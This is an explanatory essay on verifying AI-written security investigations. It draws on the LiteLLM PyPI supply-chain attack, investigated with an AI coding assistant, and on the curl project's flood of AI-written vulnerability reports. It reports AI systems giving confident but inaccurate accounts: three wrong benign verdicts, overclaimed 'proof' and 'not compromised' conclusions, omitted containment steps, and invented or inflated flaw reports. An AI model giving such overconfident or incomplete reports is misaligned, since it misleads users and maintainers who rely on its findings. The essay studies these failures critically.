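# Can people without security expertise verify AI-written security investigations, and what does reading the reasoning catch?

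## What does it mean to verify an AI-written security investigation?

An AI-written security investigation is a language model's account of what happened in a possible security incident, ending in a verdict, usually "malicious" or "benign". Most begin with an alert, an automatic notice that some activity on a computer or network may be hostile. Larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems and investigates the alerts. The team starts with triage, which means deciding which alerts to pursue and which to close. There are usually far more alerts than people to look at them, and nearly all concern harmless activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real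 attack.

By late 2026 many teams had handed part of this work to AI, though the figures vary with the question asked. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, comes closest to providing an independent count. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covered AI and machine-learning tools of every kind, and found that 79% of 444 respondents used them and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) asked about particular uses, and incident investigation was the most common, at 47%. That second survey is not fully independent, because Bromiley works for a company that sells AI investigation, and SANS (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and twelve other firms as the survey's sponsors.

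Estimates of AI working more or less alone run lower, and most come from vendors. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such a system, used AI for autonomous investigations. Yet the research firm Gartner estimated that stand-alone AI investigators had reached only 1% to 5% of their market, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports that the security firm Flashpoint found that 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI of any kind. On these figures, probably fewer than half of teams use AI in investigations and many fewer leave it to work unattended.

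People who use these systems know that the systems make mistakes. Two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents had followed AI guidance in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than twenty times. ISC2 (2026), a non-profit membership body for the profession, surveyed 856 security workers who use AI. It found that 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, and 63% were spending more time than before checking AI output. Surveys can only capture errors that somebody noticed. Crowley worries about the errors that go unnoticed in "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

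### The parts of an investigation

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm in Ghent has only ever logged in to her email from Belgium. One Tuesday afternoon, someone logs in to her account from Lisbon, and the firm's monitoring software raises an alert. An AI system investigates by searching the logs, which are computers' records of events such as logins, program launches and network connections.

The device identifier in the login record matches the bookkeeper's company laptop in the firm's equipment list. Her calendar shows a three-day accounting conference in Lisbon, starting on the Monday. The system also checks her mailbox settings for new rules that forward or hide messages, which intruders often add, and finds none. It then writes in its report that an unfamiliar country can mean a stolen password, but that a thief with only the password would be using another device, and the conference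 explains the country. It concludes with high confidence that the login is benign.

The login record, the equipment list, the calendar entry and the mailbox settings are the report's cited evidence, meaning the log lines, files or records that an investigation names to support a claim. The passage about the thief and the conference is part of the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model presents, in full or in summary, as its path to an answer. Whether the trace describes how the model actually reached its verdict is a separate question from whether its argument is sound.

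Commercial systems produce similar reports. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the manual for one of them, describes an investigation as consisting of a verdict, a confidence level, a short explanation, a timeline of the steps taken and suggestions for further work. An investigation takes a minute on average. Microsoft offers a similar agent, which shows a verdict with the key evidence and lets the analyst open a view of the steps behind it.

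Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small experimental version that is easier to follow. They gave a language model an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and an overview of a web server's network logs. The model chose up to four ready-made searches, could add one of its own, and picked keywords to look for in the remaining logs. A second call to the model summarised the results. A third call turned the summary into a verdict (malicious, benign or uncertain) or sent the case back for one more round. One sample output listed 286 failed logins for the user "daryl", all from one address, and gave a verdict of "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9.

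For anyone checking the result, it matters that each database search returned at most five rows and that the call that produced the verdict received only the summary, not the underlying logs. A mistake in the summary would therefore carry over into the verdict. The model wrote the 0.9 as part of its text, so it is not a measured success rate.

### Four things a checker might establish

To "verify" the Lisbon report could mean finding out any of the following:

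- whether the cited records exist and contain what the report claims
- whether the conclusion follows from them
- whether the AI left anything important unexamined
- whether the verdict is true

People tend to run these together, but each can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose the login record lists the bookkeeper's private tablet, but the AI wrote "company laptop." The citation is false, though the conclusion would follow if the record were as described. The AI also looked in all the right places, and the bookkeeper did log in from the conference, on her tablet. A checker who opens the record will catch an error in a report whose verdict is right.

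A report can also cite all its evidence accurately and reach a true verdict through a bad argument. For example, it might conclude that the login was legitimate because it happened during working hours. The login was legitimate, but its timing is poor evidence of that, since intruders also log in during working hours. The laptop and the conference would have made a good argument, but the AI didn't use them, even though it had found both.

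An omission is harder to see. Suppose the AI never opened the mailbox settings. The evidence it cites is accurate and makes the bookkeeper by far the most likely person to have logged in, and it was her. No forwarding rule existed, so the skipped step did no harm. But if an intruder had got into the mailbox a month earlier and left a rule copying every invoice to an outside address, the report would have read exactly the same. Suspicious mailbox rules are common enough that Microsoft's agent handles them as a separate alert type. Google's agent ends an investigation after the initial assessment if it rates the alert as low risk, so it never runs the later searches.

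In the last case, the records are genuine, the argument is sensible, and the AI has opened every log the firm has, but the verdict is false. At ten past three, the bookkeeper was at a lecture. Someone had got into her hotel room and was reading her mail on her laptop, using the password saved in the browser. The logs can't show whether she or a stranger was typing.

So a report can pass checks of its citations, argument and coverage and still be wrong, although passing all three should make it much more likely to be right. The checks also require different things. Comparing a citation with its record requires access to the record and the ability to read it. Judging the argument requires some idea of what attackers do. Noticing an omission requires knowing what else there was to look at, and establishing whether the verdict is true may require a fact that no log contains.

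People are also less likely to check some verdicts than others. Microsoft's agent closes an alert itself when it judges the alert to be a false alarm, but leaves the incident open for an analyst when its verdict is "malicious". An analyst will therefore probably read a wrong "malicious" verdict but may not see a wrong "benign" one. Dropzone AI calls a wrong "benign" verdict the worst failure such a system can have.

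### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist is a person without security training, such as the bookkeeper, the owner of her firm, or a software engineer who reads code all day but has never investigated an intrusion. An analyst is someone trained to investigate alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe how SOCs usually divide the work: junior analysts triage alerts, more experienced analysts investigate those the juniors escalate, and the most senior search for attacks that raised no alert.

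The knowledge that security training teaches can be quite small and specific. The 286 failed logins in the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues all came from 127.0.0.1, which looks to a lay reader like an attacker's address. It is the address a computer uses for itself, so an analyst would want to know which program on the server was passing the attempts along and where they had originated. The model's verdict was correct, and its citation may well have been too, but a reader who didn't know what 127.0.0.1 means would still have misunderstood the attack.

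Non-specialists have knowledge of their own, though, and in the Lisbon case it is more useful than security expertise. The bookkeeper knows whether she went to the conference, whether she owns a tablet, and where her laptop was at ten past three. The owner knows whether the firm has any business in Portugal. An analyst at an outside monitoring company would have to ask them. Dropzone AI says that most wrong answers from these systems come from missing context and few from made-up information. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible, and Microsoft likewise lets analysts teach its agent about their organisation in plain language, so far only for email alerts.

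Local knowledge can also mislead. A laptop with an open mail program may log in by itself, so a user who was away from the keyboard can't conclude that somebody else logged in.

### Measuring whether a reader catches errors

Researchers can test how well people check AI answers by giving them a mix of right and wrong ones to accept or reject. Often the researchers insert the errors themselves (planted errors) so that they know what there is to find. The invented counts below are for two readers who each see the same 100 investigations, 90 correct and 10 wrong.

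| | Reader who checks | Reader who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct investigations accepted | 81 of 90 (90%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Wrong investigations accepted | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| False alarms (correct investigations rejected) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| Accuracy (right decisions out of 100) | 81 + 6 = 87% | 90 + 0 = 90% |

A wrong acceptance is accepting a wrong answer, and a false alarm is reporting an error where there is none. SOC staff also use the term "false positive" for an alert about harmless activity, but that is a mistake by the detection software, not by the person reading the report. Accuracy is measured by counting all the right decisions, both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

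The reader who accepts every report without checking has the higher accuracy, 90%, despite catching none of the ten errors. That reader would get the same score without being able to read the reports. People with automation bias, the habit of following a machine's answer without question, would produce the same results. An accuracy figure also means little without knowing how many of the investigations were wrong. If half of the 100 were wrong and both readers behaved as before, the ranking would reverse, with the reader who checks scoring 75% and the other 50%.

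The gap between the two acceptance rates is more informative. The reader who checks accepts 90% of the correct investigations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap is zero for a reader who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss.

The same problem arises when scoring the AI's own verdicts. As a baseline, Eilertsen and colleagues had four fairly small models give verdicts without searching the logs, 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. Google's Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time, often with no justification. It was therefore right on every harmless case and wrong on every attack, and its average of 50% was the best of the four. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored zero because it answered "uncertain" every time, which was arguably the sensible response to so little evidence.

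In a working SOC the effect is far more extreme. At the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about ten of every 100,000 alerts would be linked to a real attack, so a system that closed every alert unread would be 99.99% accurate. To notice the missed attacks, a team would have to track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. Only 25% of Bromiley's respondents did so, and 17% formally tracked the false-positive rate. The most common measure of success, used by 45%, was the time and money saved.

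## How did an engineer without security training check an AI's malware investigation?

On 24 March 2026, Callum McMahon's laptop froze while running about 11,000 copies of a Python command he didn't recognise. McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, forced the machine to restart at 11:09 UTC. Four minutes later he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to find out what had happened. Claude Code can search files and run commands on its user's computer. It gave him three wrong explanations, all involving harmless causes, before it found malware at 11:40.

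FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the conversation with a few redactions. It is a rare record of a non-specialist checking an AI investigation while it was still wrong. McMahon, who posts on the forum Hacker News as Fibonar, describes himself as a machine-learning engineer with no background in security research. But he was familiar with running processes and software packages, which made him far better placed to check the investigation than the bookkeeper in Ghent would have been.

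The malware came from PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public site where programmers download ready-made code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had obtained a key for publishing LiteLLM, a package that people install 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies. The attackers uploaded two poisoned versions, 1.82.7 at 10:39 and 1.82.8 at 10:52.

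Version 1.82.8 contained a .pth file, which can hold code that Python runs every time it starts. This one launched another copy of Python to run a password-stealing program encoded in base64, a way of representing data as plain text. The new copy read the same .pth file as it started and launched another copy, and so on until the laptop seized up. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this runaway copying, known as a fork bomb, a bug in the malware.

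At 10:58 McMahon's code editor, Cursor, started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, which he had not installed himself. The installer fetched the newest version, which was six minutes old.

### Three innocent explanations

Claude first answered that the encoded commands were "not malware". It explained that Python tools, including Claude Code, pass snippets of code in base64 to avoid trouble with quotation marks, and that one of these tools had probably got stuck in a loop. Its answer included a timeline of the shutdown, a diagram of which program had started which, and a list of good news.

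Claude's first theory, that a runaway loop rather than malware had caused the freeze, was convincing. Programs do encode code for harmless reasons, McMahon used Claude Code heavily, and an assistant that blames itself doesn't seem to be making excuses. The aggregator daily.dev (2026) even summarised the whole transcript as reaching that conclusion, the opposite of what the investigation found.

The evidence came from the wrong event, a shutdown at 01:36 that morning, more than nine hours before the poisoned package existed. McMahon had seen 11,000 processes, but the shutdown record listed 162. Only 21 of them were Python, and some of those were about 38 hours old. The record also didn't show any base64. It contained the name of a Python function that runs code supplied on the command line, and Claude filled in the encoded command from McMahon's description.

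Claude also reported finding no persistence, meaning any way for malware to survive a restart, after checking scheduled tasks and programs that launch at startup. That may have been accurate for the places it searched. But an empty file called sysmon.py had appeared in a settings folder at 11:07, and Claude later identified it as the start of a backdoor that the forced restart had cut short. The poisoned package was also still on the disk and could run again whenever Cursor started the plugin, so "clean after reboot" was not a safe conclusion.

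McMahon then typed in the first few dozen characters of the encoded text from a phone photo he had taken of the frozen screen. They decoded to two lines that load Python's standard tools for starting other programs and making temporary files. Claude considered this typical of its own helper scripts and said the cause was "almost certainly" a stuck Claude Code session. It had become more confident even though a great deal of both harmless code and malware begins with those two lines.

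McMahon went along with this theory and asked Claude to search the Claude Code logs. The logs showed no session between 09:43 and 11:08, which should have counted against the theory. Claude instead returned to the 01:36 shutdown, saying it showed the same symptoms. It also now said there were 21 orphaned Python processes (ones whose parent program had died), after saying 14 in its first answer. Anyone comparing the two answers could have noticed the discrepancy without knowing what an orphaned process is.

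Claude's third explanation was its best. Claude wrote that Cursor had started updating itself at 10:59 and had shut down badly, leaving behind processes that kept relaunching a routine search for installed copies of Python. This time the evidence came from the right morning, with real log errors and a timeline to the minute. The timeline also showed the plugin downloading LiteLLM at 10:58. Both events happened just before the freeze, but Claude blamed the update and passed over the download. It advised McMahon to turn off automatic updates and cap the number of processes his laptop could run. The cap might have prevented another freeze without stopping the malware from stealing passwords.

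### What changed the verdict

McMahon caught one error by reading. He told Claude that he had not been at his laptop at 1:36 a.m. and that he thought the earlier shutdown was unrelated. He needed no security knowledge for this because he knew where he had been, and his correction removed the wrong evidence from the investigation. It did not lead him to the malware, since the Cursor explanation came next.

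FutureSearch says that it took "healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice. Sloan, in *Cosleuth*, says McMahon had to push Claude hard to keep going. The transcript supports Sloan's account better than FutureSearch's. In the published messages, McMahon never suggested malware before Claude did. He asked Claude to continue and offered an innocent lead, an overnight update of the laptop's operating system.

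Claude had been searching the installed packages for the encoded text in the background. After the third explanation, the search returned a match in a file called litellm_init.pth, and Claude immediately reversed its verdict. The search evidently relied on the characters from McMahon's photograph, because the restart had ended the processes and no other copy of the text had turned up. McMahon didn't ask for such a search in any of his messages. The transcript leaves out Claude's individual commands, which McMahon said had trawled his whole machine, so it doesn't show when the search began.

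His persistence therefore helped more by keeping the investigation open until better evidence came in than by making an argument. If he had closed the session after any of the first three answers, he would probably have believed that a programming tool had misbehaved.

A more experienced reader might have objected sooner. One commenter told Fibonar that base64 text passed to Python on the command line should count as highly suspicious by default. That rule would have been enough to reject "not malware" in the first answer, but identifying LiteLLM still required finding the file.

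### Checking that the malware was real

Claude was now as sure of the malware as it had been of the stuck loop. McMahon then asked whether it had really found the file and could confirm this. Claude quoted the file's first line, which contained the characters he had typed in from his phone. The match connected the file to the frozen screen, and anyone could have checked it by comparing two strings of letters. But the match was weaker evidence than it looked, because Claude already had those characters from the conversation and could in principle have repeated them. McMahon could have removed that doubt by opening the file himself.

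He then asked where the file had come from. Packages include a manifest, a list of their files with a digital fingerprint for most of them, and litellm_init.pth was on the list. That made it likely that the file had arrived as part of LiteLLM rather than from something else on the laptop. A file's presence in the manifest doesn't show that it is safe, though a non-specialist could easily take a matching fingerprint as reassurance. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that the poisoned package passed the standard fingerprint check because the attackers had published it with genuine credentials.

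In the same message, McMahon asked whether anyone had reported the problem online. He later explained that he had assumed he couldn't be the first to notice a real attack. Claude found no reports, but the package was about an hour old, so their absence was very weak evidence.

Next he had Claude print the malicious code without running it. The code gathered login keys, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud. This was the best evidence that the code had no innocent purpose. A programmer can follow such code without having studied malware, but someone who doesn't program would have to rely on Claude's summary.

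McMahon also asked where the file was on GitHub, the site where LiteLLM's developers keep their source code. Claude answered that it wasn't there, and that GitHub listed no release numbered 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Claude called this "proof", which was too strong, because developers sometimes forget to record a release. But the missing entries were evidence that the versions hadn't been released in the usual way, and they were consistent with the theft of a publishing key, which PyPI later confirmed. Most engineers know enough about how software projects publish their work to check this.

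At 11:58, as a last check, McMahon asked Claude to download the package again from PyPI inside a Docker container, isolated from the rest of the computer, and to take great care not to run it. The fresh copy contained the same file, 34,628 bytes long, with the same opening characters. In a margin note, he calls this a final sanity check that he wasn't about to blame the wrong package. The match showed that nothing on his laptop had altered the package and that PyPI was still distributing the malware.

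This was the most independent of his checks, because it used neither the laptop's stored copy nor its logs. Thinking to get a new copy and look for the same thing needs no security training, but doing it safely needs some technical skill. McMahon says he no longer had to remember the Docker commands because Claude knew them, so he relied on Claude both to run the test and to report the result. One Hacker News commenter objected to handing over this step, saying that accidentally running the script would have been a fiasco.

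But people could repeat the download without Claude, and McMahon's emails at 11:58 and 12:00 gave PyPI and LiteLLM's developers reason to check for themselves. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, reproduces the official advisory, which credits McMahon as reporter and names a separate coordinator and analyst.

The container test also helps settle a later disagreement about how long the poisoned versions were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes. Neither can be right if McMahon downloaded a poisoned version at 11:58. PyPI's own figure is 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Early accounts of incidents often contain such errors, even those by the people in charge. After attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October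 2026, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Contained* that parts of their first status updates had been inaccurate or incomplete.

The transcript page also contains a timing error. Its "72 minutes from first symptom to public disclosure" is actually the interval from the malicious upload at 10:52 to McMahon's Reddit posts at 12:04. His laptop didn't fetch the package until 10:58. The process took 51 minutes from his first question to Claude.

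### What he missed

After publishing a warning on his company's website, McMahon double-clicked the file to reread it. It opened in Cursor, which started the plugin, and the malware ran again. He wrote on Hacker News that he was on a call with his manager at the time and watched the laptop begin to freeze before he forced another restart.

A commenter who works in security found this "a bit eye opening" and said that McMahon should ideally have quarantined the machine and contacted security staff as soon as he suspected malware. The official advisory likewise recommends isolating affected systems. Claude had given McMahon a list of eight immediate actions, mostly about replacing keys and passwords, but the list did not include disconnecting the laptop or keeping Cursor closed. The advice on the list was sensible, so McMahon could not have found the problem by looking for false statements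 and would have had to know what was missing.

When Claude confirmed that the file had existed, it also said that both stored copies of this evidence had been deleted. LiteLLM advises preserving relevant files if a security team will examine them. Here the contents survived in Claude's saved output, the source of the quoted first line.

Claude also went beyond its evidence when it cleared the company's servers. It searched the company's Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run its software, for the programs that the malware was known to install there. It found none and concluded that the cluster "was not compromised". The malware had probably not spread there by that route, but the search could not rule out that someone had used McMahon's stolen credentials to read data. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), an analysis by the monitoring company's security researchers,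 advises responders to check the access logs for unusual reads of stored secrets as well.

The investigation missed parts of the attack. The same day, another user, dot_treo, investigated an apparent fork bomb and reported in *Tell HN* finding malicious code in a different file, proxy_server.py. LiteLLM says that version 1.82.8 contained both that code and the .pth file, but the proxy_server.py code does not appear in McMahon's transcript. The transcript also omits checkmarx.zone, a second internet address from which, according to Datadog, the malware downloaded more programs to run. Blocking only the address in McMahon's warning would not have stopped those downloads.

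McMahon could have followed up on version 1.82.7. Claude had noticed that, like 1.82.8, it had no GitHub release, and had suggested that PyPI check it. McMahon tested only 1.82.8, and FutureSearch added 1.82.7 to its warning at 12:30, 28 minutes after publication. Until then, a reader who found 1.82.7 on their computer could have concluded that they were safe.

The report was still useful despite these gaps. A commenter who has managed the intake of vulnerability reports for large companies praised its quality and said that good reports like it went on a fast track. McMahon had established what PyPI needed to know, which was that a named package was distributing malware. Cleaning up his laptop safely and describing the whole attack were harder, and for both he depended on Claude having left nothing out.

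### How far one success goes

The case shows that a non-specialist can see an AI's wrong verdict overturned and can confirm the right one well enough for specialists to act on it. It provides almost no evidence of how often this happens. McMahon published the transcript because he had found a major attack, and his employer, which sells AI research tools, had a commercial reason to like the story. Someone whose laptop froze and who accepted an AI's mistaken explanation about a stuck loop would have had no reason to publish the conversation. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM versions and 13 reports from users, but many of those downloads were probably automatic, so the figures don't give a detection rate.

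Luck played a large part in the discovery. McMahon attributed it to the attackers leaving the "-S" option out of a command. With that option, the new copies of Python would not have read the .pth file, the laptop would not have frozen, and he would have had no reason to ask Claude about it. How much the AI helped is also unclear. FutureSearch argues that developers without security training can now raise the alarm much faster, and McMahon did so within an hour. But by Snyk's timeline, dot_treo posted a public warning at 12:36, about half an hour after McMahon's, without mentioning whether an AI was involved.

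The case also doesn't show that people should generally keep questioning an AI that finds nothing wrong. McMahon's persistence worked because his laptop did have malware. Most frozen laptops have a more ordinary problem, and a user who keeps rejecting ordinary explanations may eventually get a dramatic one. This is one way project maintainers end up with confident reports of attacks and flaws that don't exist.

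## What happens when people report AI security findings they cannot check?

The curl project has documented such reports unusually openly. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From April 2019 to January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has written about the results throughout.

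A flaw report is a claim that a piece of code could let an attacker in, whereas an incident investigation is meant to find out whether someone got in. But in both cases, an AI can write a technical argument that its user can't judge. At curl, a team of seven experienced maintainers then judges the flaw reports.

### The bounty years

Most reports to curl's bug bounty were wrong even before AI wrote many of them. In the autumn of 2024, Stenberg counted 477 reports since the bounty began in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team had confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. Bad reports did little harm then because the team could dismiss most of them in minutes. The ones that took long were well written, whether by a person or an AI.

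The share of valid reports fell sharply in 2025, to about 5% by early July, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop", his term for careless machine-written reports. Those reports can't explain the drop, because only about 6% of the rest were valid. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other senders, and that they had hidden its use better. He has also suggested that earlier bounty hunters had already found the easy flaws.

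In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes recognisable features of the slop, including made-up function names and alarms over strcpy, a common C function for copying text. Using strcpy is dangerous only if the text can be longer than the space reserved for it, so finding it in a program proves very little. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 19 September 2025 that twice in one week, a report included code that supposedly demonstrated a flaw in curl but didn't use curl at all. The senders could have discovered this by reading the code, even without security training.

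Rejecting each report took three or four team members 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Eight such reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote.

Senders, by contrast, could expect to profit from weak reports. A minor flaw earned roughly $500, so a report with a 5% chance of being valid was worth about $25 on average, and generating one with a chatbot cost almost nothing. A rejection lowered the sender's reputation score on HackerOne, the platform that hosted the bounty, but the sender could escape the penalty by opening a new account.

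The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. By then the program had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). The project's new policy said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

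### The reports got better

Within weeks, the quality of reports had recovered. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and nearly all showed signs of AI, but 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as before the AI slop began. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than the bounty had produced in its first five and a half years.

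The AI-written reports still exaggerate. In May the curl project received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent 45 more findings in November.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
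|---|---|---|---|
| 477 bounty reports, 2019 to 2024 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) | 311 (65%) |
| 5 Mythos findings, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 OSS-Scanner findings, November 2026 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because by November the team had raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Even so, the typical mistake had changed. Two-thirds of the old reports described no problem at all, while 41 of the 45 scanner findings described a real problem but usually overstated its importance. Stenberg points out that human reporters overstate too.

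The better reports made more work for the experts. A maintainer can simply close a worthless report. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work that a genuine vulnerability requires: verifying the claim, judging its severity, writing a patch, working out when the flaw entered the code and writing a public advisory. Eighteen reports arrived on one day in May, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could recover. Since 26 October it has handled less serious reports in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work.

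### A finding that was backwards

One of the 45 scanner findings described curl's correct behaviour as a vulnerability, and the recommended replacement code would have created that vulnerability.

An invented example, based on a real flaw that curl fixed in June 2026, shows how a report can go wrong in this way. Websites store small pieces of data called cookies in a visitor's software. curl refuses a cookie set for all of "co.uk", because it would otherwise send that cookie to every site whose address ends that way. The real flaw was that "co.uk.", with an extra dot at the end, got past the check.

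Suppose that curl now removes the dot before checking. An AI reports that removing the dot lets the cookie through, and attaches a patch that leaves the dot in place. The report would be right about the attack, the lines of code and the fact that the dot matters, but wrong about which version is safe.

A reader who knew the history of the code would see the mistake at once. A programmer who didn't could still find it by running both versions against a test site that sets a cookie for "co.uk." and seeing which version accepts the cookie. Checking only that the patch installs and that curl still works would miss the error. A careful reading of the argument might miss it too, because the argument would be coherent throughout.

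Three of the five Mythos findings described no bug. They pointed to real shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already described. Such a report can describe the code's behavior accurately but wrongly claim that it breaks a promise to users. To catch that mistake, a reader needs the documentation and has to think to check it. The curl team still needed several hours to sort out the five findings.

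### Better models or better checking?

Stenberg credits the models for the better reports. When someone asked what the project had done to get them, he answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite right, since the project had just stopped paying for reports and had changed its reporting channel twice. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially" after the bounty ended. Ending payments could have driven away the people who sent unchecked work, leaving a more careful group.

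The experience of other projects favours his explanation. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, told him they were seeing the same trend, though these projects hadn't all dropped a bounty and switched channels in the same few weeks. Ruby is especially relevant because HackerOne had counted it among the projects paying bounties over the previous year. But the poll collected impressions, not counts. HackerOne's comparison covers only the number of reports, which had stayed flat or fallen slightly at Ruby, Node and Rails while curl's rose sharply. So curl's bad year may not have been typical, and its percentages shouldn't be generalised to all open-source software.

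Good AI tools were also available before the reports improved. Stenberg says that scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. Much of that period overlaps with the worst of the slop, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary senders getting access to tools that specialists already had.

It is hard to say whether senders also check more carefully, partly because the tools now do some of the checking. AI-written reports often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be one of the hardest parts of the job, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Someone who runs a reproducer and sees curl crash has real evidence, even if they don't understand why it crashed.

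Good evidence helps experts too. On 15 September, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanner reported one of the worst curl flaws in years. It was a complicated memory error that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the flaw, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

But a crash doesn't show whether an attacker could cause it or gain anything from it. Sims, in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, separates a lead, which is worth investigating, from a validated finding. For a validated finding, he wants to know what the attacker must control, which security boundary the attack crosses and what harm someone has demonstrated. The 36 scanner findings that turned out to be ordinary bugs failed roughly this test. Stenberg complains that many recent reports rely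 on combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. Judging whether a combination is likely takes knowledge of how people use the software, which a reproducer doesn't provide.

Stenberg's test for senders takes less effort. He wants every report to open with a few human-written sentences explaining the problem and the harm it does. He says anyone who can't write them needs to do more research before sending the report.

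### What a rejected report says about its sender

Some people who sent invalid reports in 2025 probably never tried to check them, since the bounty rewarded sending many reports in the hope that one was valid. Others, Stenberg thought, sincerely believed they were helping. Rejected reports from the two groups look the same, so the 5% valid rate that year can't show how badly people check AI findings. Callum McMahon, who downloaded a fresh copy of the poisoned LiteLLM package before warning anyone, had no bounty to gain and was about to put his name and his employer's to the claim.

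The records also leave out every AI finding that a sender reviewed and discarded. Suppose one person gets 100 findings from an AI, 5 of them real, and submits them all. Another gets 1,000 findings, also with 5 real ones, discards 900 of the false ones and submits the other 100. Both people's submissions are 5% valid, but the first person caught none of the AI's errors and the second caught about 90% of them. To measure how well people check findings, researchers would need to know everything the AI produced, including what was discarded.

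No one knows how many of the senders were non-specialists, either. Most people who report to curl have never done so before, many use pseudonyms, and the team doesn't ask about their experience. The records do show that in 2025, whatever the senders' motives, a handful of maintainers had to do the checking that senders hadn't done.

### Publishing only the hits

Companies that sell AI can create the opposite impression by announcing only the findings that held up. When Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026, it described thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In their Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this a "highlight reel" because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable.

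The company had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This figure measures agreement on severity. It doesn't show how many findings the model produced in total, how the 198 were chosen, or how many of the others were false. Schneier and Lie add that when independent researchers tested similar models, an AI that could detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that developers had already fixed.

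Their complaint is fair, and curl's records supply a little of what was missing, for one very heavily tested program. The records include failures, such as the four Mythos findings that the team didn't accept as vulnerabilities, as well as successes. A security engineer's week-long review in June, presumably with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability so far.

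Even a published false-alarm rate would need to define what counts as a false alarm. Of the 45 findings in November, 40 were false alarms if a valid finding had to be a vulnerability, but only 4 were if it just had to be something that needed fixing.

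## What mistakes do AI investigations make, and which ones can a reader see?

The curl maintainers could test many claims about a flaw by running the code. A reader of an incident investigation can't replay the incident, so they have to rely on the report, the records it cites and what they know about the organisation. Some mistakes are visible in the report itself, while others show up only when the reader opens a cited record or knows what the organisation normally does. The hardest mistakes to notice come from searches the AI never ran or logs it never had.

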